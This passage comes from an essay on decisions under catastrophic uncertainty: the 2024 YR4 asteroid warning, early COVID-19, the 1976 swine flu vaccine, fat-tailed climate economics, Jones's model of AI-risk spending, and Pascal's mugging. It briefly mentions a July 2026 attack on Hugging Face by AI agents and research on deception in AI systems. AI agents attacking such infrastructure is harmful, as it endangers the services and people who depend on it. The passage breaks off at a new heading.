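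SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that IAWN began to prepare its notification once three separate centres had calculated the impact probability and agreed that it had passed 1%. The table shows the probability from then on, using figures from SMPAG, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

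| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Response or new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | Probability is above the warning threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first ever official impact notification |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG calls it premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations resume after a full moon |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New data arrive overnight |
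| 20 February | 0.28% | More data arrive overnight |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues the all-clear the next day |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to almost nothing within five days. While the probability was still high, ESA, the European Space Agency, explained that such figures often rise before they drop to zero. Each observation shrinks the region where the asteroid might be on the date in question. As long as the Earth is still inside that region, it takes up a growing share of it, so the probability rises. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls to almost zero.

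People responded to 2024 YR4 almost entirely by observing it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers rechecked their earliest measurements, searched old images for earlier sightings and used larger and larger telescopes as the asteroid faded. Time on those telescopes is scarce, but it costs very little compared with a mission to deflect an asteroid. In the terms used above, the agencies were right to put off the precaution because *d* was close to zero in February 2025 and acting would have been expensive.

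But they couldn't have waited much longer, because after April 2025 the asteroid would be too faint to see from Earth until about June 2028. By then it would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), an account of a search for earlier images of the asteroid. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) had planned to notify governments again if the chance of impact was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view, or if it rose above 10%, the agreed level for planning on the ground.

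If the figure had stayed at 3% in April, space agencies would have had to choose between building a spacecraft they would probably never need and waiting for evidence that would come too late to use. The warning came almost eight years ahead, but they could wait only about three months without losing anything.

Extra effort can sometimes produce evidence sooner. When the asteroid faded from view, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and most people assumed it would not be seen again before 2028. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it, and used them to rule out that impact as well.

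### An outbreak that doubles every week

In *How Fast Will the New Coronavirus Spread* (Bloomberg Opinion, 3 March 2020), the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at the number of cases, which by some estimates was doubling about every seven days, and expected a public health crisis within months. "Base-raters" noted that severe pandemics had been rare and that the SARS and Ebola outbreaks had largely petered out. They thought the worst scenarios were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly what would prevent them.

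Cowen noted that research on forecasting often favours people who start from base rates, because most of the world doesn't change quickly, but that base rates hadn't helped people foresee the 2008 financial crisis. He didn't know which camp was right about the virus, but said his concerns were rising. Eight days later the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

If cases double every seven days, a government that waits two weeks for clearer data faces an outbreak four times as large. After four weeks the outbreak is 16 times as large, and after ten weeks about 1,000 times. If the government then takes the same measures it would have taken at the start, and they work equally well, later cases and deaths will be higher by the same factor.

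This growth can't continue indefinitely. Cowen mentioned that immunity would eventually slow the spread and that people were already cancelling conferences. But in the early weeks, each week of delay roughly doubled the problem. The evidence most likely to convince a base-rater was the spread of the virus, so by the time he was sure, much of the harm would be unavoidable.

Alexander uses the column to show the danger of setting aside a risk because it rests on unproven assumptions. In early 2020, some people said there was "no evidence" that the coronavirus would cause a pandemic, since that required it to spread as easily in other countries as it had in China. Whether it would was unproven but could be settled by research, which makes this part of the risk speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, yet the answer came too late for anyone who had waited for it.

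They could correctly reply that nobody needed a speculative argument to prepare for a pandemic, because pandemics have happened many times. A government could have acted on the base rate alone by keeping spare hospital capacity, which Cowen said the United States lacked. But in March 2020 nobody could know from the base rate whether this virus would die out like SARS.

The case for acting early was also stronger for some measures than for others. Ordering tests and masks would have cost little if the virus had died out. Closing schools and businesses was far more expensive, and the growth in cases doesn't by itself show that every closure was justified.

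### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In February 1976, doctors found a new strain of influenza among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Tests showed it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

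*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account. David Sencer was the director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) and lost his job over the programme. The CDC's expert advisers agreed in March 1976 that a pandemic was possible. Most later recalled that they had privately put the probability between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss the numbers at the time.

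They also had little time. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production couldn't restart for several months. One adviser wanted to make the vaccine and store it until there were more signs of the virus. The others recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford agreed. A memo to the responsible minister argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

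The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people, about a fifth of the population, in ten weeks. No pandemic came. But doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), 1,098 people developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, and 532 of them had recently been vaccinated. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The study attributed just under one case per 100,000 adult vaccinations to the vaccine, or a little under 450 cases for 45 million people.

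That doesn't prove the decision was wrong. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, and vaccinating a fifth of the population would have prevented a fifth of those deaths. If the probability of such a pandemic was 2%, the programme would have prevented 400 expected deaths, and at 20% it would have prevented 4,000. The programme looks like a reasonable gamble when those figures are compared with fewer than 450 cases of an illness from which most patients recover.

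Officials couldn't have made that comparison in March, though, because nobody knew about the side effect. A trial of 5,000 people has only about a 5% chance of producing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. Precautions like this one can carry small risks that nobody knows about in advance.

Storing the vaccine might have been better still, because it would have kept the option of vaccinating people while sparing them the side effects if the virus didn't return. But officials worried at the time that influenza might spread faster than they could distribute the vaccine. Their worry seems reasonable, since the programme took ten weeks to reach 45 million people, and infections that doubled every week would have grown about a thousandfold in that time.

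The programme also lacked agreed thresholds like those astronomers had in 2025. One adviser asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make the government change its plans. That would have been a good question to answer publicly before the vaccinations began. Sencer and Millar think the programme became harder to modify or stop because the president had made it his own. They mention that one newspaper headline called it the "Swine Flu Fiasco", so the false alarm probably also reduced public trust in the government.

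### Which case does AI resemble?

The cases differ in whether the evidence comes before the harm, how quickly the harm grows and how much damage a false alarm does. For AI, the first two depend on which account of the technology is right.

| Warning | When would the evidence come? | How quickly would the harm grow? | What would a false alarm cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Years before impact | No harm until impact | Telescope time |
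| COVID-19 | As the virus spread | Doubling about every week | Little for supplies, a lot for closures |
| Swine flu | Perhaps only once it spread | Perhaps faster than vaccination | $137 million and up to 450 illnesses |
| AI, gradual change | Over years of use | Slowly | Depends on the measure |
| AI, fast takeoff | Perhaps only during the takeoff | Faster as AI improves | Depends on the measure |

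Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the asteroid is partly right about evidence, because researchers can study deception in today's AI systems without waiting for a disaster. But astronomers knew the laws that govern an asteroid's orbit, so they could be confident that more observations would show whether it would hit Earth. Three centres working from the same data also reached the same impact probability. Nobody knows how well findings about one AI system will apply to a much more capable one, and participants in the extinction tournament still disagreed after four months of argument.

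The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more like the outbreak at Fort Dix. In both cases, something people had feared in theory happened on a small scale and then stopped. Officials in 1976 couldn't tell whether they had seen the start of a pandemic or an isolated outbreak, and a contained attack by AI agents leaves much the same doubt.

How much a delay matters depends on whether AI research accelerates. In the AI 2027 scenario, overall AI progress in June 2027 runs at about five times its normal pace. A government that took three months to review new evidence would then be as far behind as if it had taken 15 months at today's pace. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be gradual, it would be only about three months behind. So a planner who expects gradual change, and therefore waits to see whether research will accelerate, has already assumed that it won't.

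How much is lost in a false alarm depends mostly on the measure taken. Research and monitoring are like telescope time, and both sides want more of them. Training officials or writing emergency plans is more like storing vaccine, since it costs money now but leaves the decision to act until later. Restrictions on who may develop or release AI are closer to vaccinating everyone, because they have immediate drawbacks and may have others that nobody foresaw.

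For AI, the asteroid case therefore supports spending generously on research, but it is a weak reason to put off everything else. Some preparations take a long time, and the chance to make them can disappear, as it nearly did when the roosters were due for slaughter. A planner who takes a fast takeoff seriously should look for such preparations that are cheap enough to justify before the evidence is in.

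### Does hindsight choose the examples?

COVID-19 is a convenient example for anyone who wants governments to heed warnings, because that warning proved true. Alexander himself asks whether it is unfair to cite the pandemic and leave out warnings such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when some people feared that gas from the comet's tail would poison them. He replies that he wants only sensible decisions under uncertainty, using expert judgement, common sense and a comparison of risks and benefits.

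That defends his principle, but his other examples have the same bias. He cites climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and the cost of housing as problems that people wish earlier generations had prepared for. People more easily forget precautions against dangers that never appeared, or precautions that worked so well that nothing happened.

A fairer test would count every warning of similar strength, whatever came of it, and with asteroids this is possible. Micheli and colleagues note that before 2024 YR4, the most serious case was Apophis, which in late 2004 briefly had almost a 3% chance of hitting the Earth. Both warnings were false alarms. If each asteroid had a 3% chance of impact, the chance that both would miss was about 94%, so two false alarms are no sign that the astronomers exaggerated. Even with 30 such asteroids, there would be a 40% chance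 that none would hit the Earth.

The same reasoning applies to the viruses. An adviser who gave swine flu a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic wasn't proved wrong when it didn't become one, and the COVID-19 pandemic alone doesn't show that people who relied on base rates in March 2020 were foolish. If they made a mistake, it was to treat a low base rate as a reason to wait when waiting risked so much harm, and that criticism would have been just as sound if the virus had died out in April.

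AI has no comparable set of warnings to count, and the cases here can't make up for that. They help a planner judge how much harm waiting might do if a warning is true, but not how likely the warning is to be true.

Sencer and Millar draw a bolder lesson from 1976, that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They were defending their own decision, but the rule has some appeal when everyone agrees which choice is the cautious one. People mostly agreed in 1976, since vaccination was a familiar way to protect against influenza. If restrictions on AI might increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a planner can't follow the rule until she works out which policy would be the overreaction.

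## What economists would pay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe: climate and AI

Economists usually decide what a precaution is worth by comparing its cost with the expected harm it would prevent. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected harm from climate change might have no upper limit. Jones (2025) applied the same method to the danger that AI kills everyone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Both results depend heavily on improbable outcomes, but Jones's can be reached without Weitzman's almost unlimited losses, using only the value that American agencies already put on preventing a death.

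### Models built on the likely amount of warming

Economists use integrated assessment models, which link economic growth to the climate, to estimate the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. The Harvard economist Weitzman complained that most of these models treated central forecasts of damage as certain. The few that allowed for uncertainty cut off the most extreme outcomes at an arbitrary point. Even a model that simulates thousands of random futures may never draw the ones that matter most.

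Modellers also have to guess the damage at temperatures nobody has experienced. They fit a curve to the expected damage from 2°C or 3°C of warming and extend it upward. One common curve reduces consumption to 1/(1 + γ*T*²) of what it would otherwise have been, where *T* is the warming and γ is a constant. Weitzman preferred exp(−γ*T*²), and no existing data can show which is right. If both curves reduce consumption by 3% at 2°C, they are nearly identical up to about 5°C, but at 20°C the first leaves 24% of consumption and the second less than 5%.

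The Intercept quotes three other economists, Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor, who share the complaint and call such models "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk".

### Where the fat tail comes from

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, but said it couldn't exclude much higher values.

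The reason is feedback. A doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming by itself, but warming has effects that cause further warming, such as more water vapour in the air. If *g* measures the strength of this feedback, the sensitivity is

*S* = 1.2 / (1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.6, *S* is 3°C. If scientists could be wrong about *g* by 0.3 in either direction, *S* could be as low as 1.7°C or as high as 12°C. Equal uncertainty in both directions about the feedback therefore leaves much more room for warming above 3°C than below it.

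Weitzman averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies and got a 5% chance that *S* exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing permafrost, which one study estimated would add 0.067 to *g*. This raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude".

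He also made a more general argument that doesn't depend on the climate. Under a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. But people usually have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and the true one may be larger. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution. With about ten observations, the chance of such a result rises to about one in 3,700. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

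A tail is fat if the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), by the MIT economist Robert Pindyck, compares two distributions that both put the chance of at least 4.5°C of warming at about 10%.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
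| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20°C, the fat-tailed forecast gives a probability about 380 times as high as the thin-tailed forecast does. A planner who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and might think the thin-tailed forecast slightly more worrying.

### The dismal theorem

A fat tail isn't enough to make the expected loss unlimited. The result also needs an assumption about how much people value consumption when they have very little. Economists often use the utility function

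*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where *C* is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. The value of one more unit of consumption, called marginal utility, is then *C*^(−η). With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. He averages the value of that unit over all possible futures. Worse futures are less probable, but the extra unit is worth more in them. If the probability distribution has a thin tail, probability falls fast enough to keep the average finite. If the tail is fat, the value of the unit can rise faster than the probability falls, and the average keeps growing as the calculation includes worse futures.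 Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

Pindyck illustrates this with a simple model. Consumption is 1/(1 + *T*), so with η = 2 an extra unit is worth (1 + *T*)². Futures with up to 10°C of warming contribute 11.8 to the average under the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 under the fat-tailed one. Including futures up to 100°C changes these figures to 13 and 41, and including futures up to 1,000°C changes them to 13 and 198. The Earth won't warm by 1,000°C, but the modeller's choice of cutoff affects the fat-tailed answer far more than the thin-tailed one.

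Taken literally, the theorem tells people to sacrifice almost all their income for a slight reduction in warming. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He put a floor under consumption, below which civilisation dies, and tied it to a number λ, the value of civilisation as a multiple of current consumption. With η = 2, his formulas imply that the share of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe of probability *q* is

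*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ).

If *q* is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, the share is 5/6, or 83%. If λ is 100, roughly the figure economists use for one person's life, the share is 33%. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows how to choose. This dependence is the more serious part of the theorem, and most of the objections to the infinity do not refute it.

### How other economists replied

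William Nordhaus, who built the best-known integrated assessment model, thought the assumption about near-zero consumption was unrealistic. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay no matter how small the chance of impact, even if it is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. This objection is good against the literal theorem but weaker against the version with a floor, in which the loss is large but finite.

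Nordhaus also looked for evidence of how fat the tail is. He collected ten-year falls in output per head for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of his observations, mostly because of wars and collapses in commodity prices. Even so, larger falls became rare quickly enough that, by his calculation, the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4. Economists more often use about 2. But these data are weak evidence about a global collapse, because a collapsing country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, while the whole world can't. The most extreme observations also all came from one country, Liberia.

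Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C, which would cut off the tail. He also criticised Weitzman's averaging of the 22 studies, which would be right only if they all used the same data. Weitzman replied that even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows what 12°C would do to human welfare, so the losses could still be open-ended.

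Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that the theorem does not account for what any policy could achieve. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever people did, they would add enormously to the expected loss without strengthening the case for any particular defence. The earlier comparison of policies A and B depended on the same point.

Pindyck caps marginal utility instead, on the grounds that "very large" is different from infinite. With a cap, the fat tail doesn't always justify more spending. If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C of warming, its average is 10.4 under the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 under the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed one gives moderate warming a higher probability. If it stops rising at 15°C, the average is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and 17 under the fat-tailed one. A planner therefore needs to know how bad the outcomes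 in the tail are and at what point they stop getting worse, as well as whether the tail is fat.

He thinks much of the dispute is unnecessary, because if a near-existential threat has a small but significant probability and people can reduce it at reasonable cost, they should, whatever the shape of the distribution. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies and found that people should generally pay less than 2% of consumption to limit warming, except under extreme assumptions.

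People would also pay to avoid catastrophes other than climate change. Pindyck gives the hypothetical example of 12 possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. They can't spend 120% of GDP, so they would have to pay less for each. Weitzman had listed about half a dozen such dangers, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was the most worrying because he estimated that a climate cataclysm was about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact over the same two centuries, but he made no such comparison for runaway computers.

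Climate change also differs from a fast takeoff in its timing. The economist behind Stand Up Economist and the climate scientist Gerard Roe emphasise in a joint paper that the oceans warm slowly and that very high climate sensitivities take a long time to have their full effect. People would probably have generations to adapt to the worst warming, but they might have only months in a fast takeoff.

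Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. Those ideas apply to AI more easily than the theorem does, because nobody has a set of studies from which to estimate the probability of extreme harm from AI.

### What a 1% risk of death is worth

Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, starts his calculation from the value of a statistical life and doesn't need to assume an unlimited loss. This value is a price for small reductions in risk, not for any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life for the group. American agencies use figures of about that size or higher when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

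At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. American GDP per head is about $85,000 a year, so the sum is more than a year's income. That is less absurd than it sounds, because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, which might be 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income.

The calculation goes beyond the evidence, which comes mostly from what people pay to avoid small risks. A 1% risk is a thousand times larger than a risk of one in 100,000. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid the smaller risk would probably pay less than $100,000 to avoid the larger one, because she can find $100 by skipping a dinner out but might have to sell her house to find $100,000.

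Jones cites COVID-19 as evidence that people make large sacrifices of this kind. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount to sacrifice.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In the full model, a typical person decides how much income to give up to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

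The model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
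| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective measures can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the recommended share of GDP is lower than in the baseline, because less money is needed. But Jones finds that the best amount to spend is zero if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

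He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, letting the initial risk vary between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

### A problem with the units

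The baseline recommendation is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. The model measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period, so one unit of income is ten years' worth. It then values a life at 180 of those units, although the 180 is a number of years. This makes life about ten times too valuable relative to the spending.

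With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000. Even the first dollar spent would bring only about 40 cents of benefit. If one future generation were counted in the way Jones suggests, the benefit would triple, and the first dollar would return about $1.20.

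This weakens the 15.8% figure much more than the general argument. The simple calculation of $100,000 for removing a 1% risk is still correct, but the step from there to a budget fails because the baseline assumes that spending achieves so little. That assumption is a guess about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, which nobody will do, and it is a poor guide to what a modest budget could achieve. The most promising research and security measures would presumably be funded first, and they might achieve far more per dollar than the average over such a vast programme.

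A small programme would have to reduce the risk only slightly to be worth its cost. Suppose the United States spent 0.1% of one year's GDP, or $85 per person. At $10 million per life, the money is well spent if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least one in 118,000. For someone who thinks the risk is 1%, that means reducing it to 0.99915%. It's easy to believe that a good programme could do this, though nobody could measure such a small change.

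### Leaving out distant generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley prefer to make the case to democratic governments with ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation. Many people who worry about extinction are longtermists, who think that making the far future go well is among the most important things anyone can do, and they often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this is the wrong argument to give a democratic government, because many voters don't accept its premise and it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

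They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an average American's risk of dying in one within ten years is about 1%. They estimate that this is roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

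More than half of that 1% comes from Ord's figure for AI, which Shulman and Thornley describe as among the most speculative they use. Without AI, the total would be about 0.45%. The extinction tournament's medians imply an AI risk of about 0.4% per decade for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters, again assuming it is spread evenly over time. At $10 million per life, eliminating that risk would be worth $39,000 to each American on the experts' figure and $5,000 on the superforecasters'. The gap matters a great deal for a large budget but may not matter at all for a cheap and effective measure. Shulman and Thornley similarly say it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

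At probabilities anywhere near 1%, the case for spending doesn't depend on astronomical stakes or on concern for people who don't yet exist. This answers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for rejecting such calculations, that some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad and others don't. A government that already values a life at $10 million for road safety can use the same figure here without adopting a controversial philosophy. Their other reasons still apply, so the planner still needs a probability she can defend and measures that work.

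The measures are easier to name for pandemics than for AI. Shulman and Thornley list better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories and ways to detect engineered pathogens. Most of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks. Jones doesn't say what the money should be spent on, though he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

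His model also assumes that the only drawback of reducing the risk is the expense. It takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. Slowing AI down, by contrast, would also delay its benefits. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI lowers ordinary mortality, people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk of extinction to get it. If a restriction delayed new medicines by several years, more people would die, and a planner would have to value those lives at $10 million each too.

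## Pascal's mugging: does the argument rest on tiny probabilities?

The economists' calculation needs no exotic assumptions at a probability of 1%. Minimizing expected harm leads to much stranger choices when the probability is one in a trillion and the harm is vast enough to make up for it. Someone who follows the rule even then accepts fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good and any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to make the chance the better choice, and likewise for harms. If the case against planning around the median outcome depends on fanaticism, many people will reasonably reject it.

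### The mugger's offer

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead offers to come to Pascal's house the next day and repay him many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times his money. He thinks a promise of 2,000 times his money is much less likely to be kept, because he doubts the man has that much.

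The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible and asks for the exact probability that he has these powers and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return. The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

at a price of one. Pascal believes in maximising expected value and puts no limit on the value of happy days. He can find no mistake in the sum, so he hands over the wallet. A lower probability wouldn't have saved him, since the mugger could have named a bigger number.

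Perhaps Pascal should have believed the magical promise less as it grew, as he did with the money. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the blog post that named the problem, explains why this may not be enough. In its version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

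One formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. Adding an arrow to the notation for the stranger's number takes only a few more digits, so the probability of the threat falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one.

Some readers of the post replied that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with so many lives at stake, the slightest difference between the two probabilities would decide the matter. Another reader pointed out that someone who pays once will soon meet more muggers. That is a sensible reason to refuse, but its weight is finite, so the stranger can always outweigh it by adding arrows to the number of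 lives threatened.

Yudkowsky presented this as a problem for an AI system programmed to calculate this way. He expected people to laugh off the threat and plan for what would almost certainly happen, which is close to planning around the median outcome. A planner who did that in the earlier two-world example ignored 84% of the expected harm, yet doing so seems the only sane response to the mugging.

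### Future lives in place of magic

The mugging needs an incredible promise, but a large enough future can have the same effect. Suppose a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years. The number of future lives is then

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶.

If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, lowering its probability by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. The number of future lives could be much larger if people settle other planets.

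*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) cites Bostrom's 2013 work on existential risk as one of several arguments for prioritizing humanity's long-term survival because so many good lives could follow. Such arguments don't require fanaticism if people can lower the risk appreciably. But the same stakes would let even a minute chance override almost anything else.

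*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns this into a new mugging. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a free pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the pint prevents extinction would be worth 10 lives, but that would be an odd reason to buy the drink.

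In 2020, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tested longtermism with simple models and found that it does well if people simply maximise expected value. Under some assumptions about the world, however, that result comes mostly from tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who are longtermists themselves, regard such reliance on tiny probabilities, known as fanaticism, as one of the strongest objections to their view, according to *Summary*, an online digest of a paper on the subject.

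### A thousand good trades

Even if Pascal gave up expected value, he could still be led to bet on a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

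A shorter ladder shows the same problem. In this one, each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and the probability by 0.99.

| Trades made | Probability | Years of happy life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade seems like an improvement because it offers ten times as much life at a probability only 1% lower. But someone who makes all 1,000 trades has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything. If that is a bad exchange, it is hard to say which trade was the mistake.

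There are three ways to respond. A person can make every trade and accept the result, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. She can refuse at some point because no increase in the payoff could make up for a slight fall in its probability, which they call timidity. Or she can agree that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This rejects transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

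A practical drawback of non-transitivity is that it can leave her with no best choice. Suppose she may choose any ticket on the ladder, and she thinks the certain year is better than the final ticket. Every ticket is then worse than some other ticket.

Recklessness conflicts with simple principles too. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the game is worth more than any prize in it. Suppose a player has a ticket to one such game and could swap it for a ticket to another. Whatever she wins, she will wish she had the other ticket, although the two were equally good before she played. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who accepts recklessness faces a game like this, even if she rejects expected value.

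### What it costs to stop

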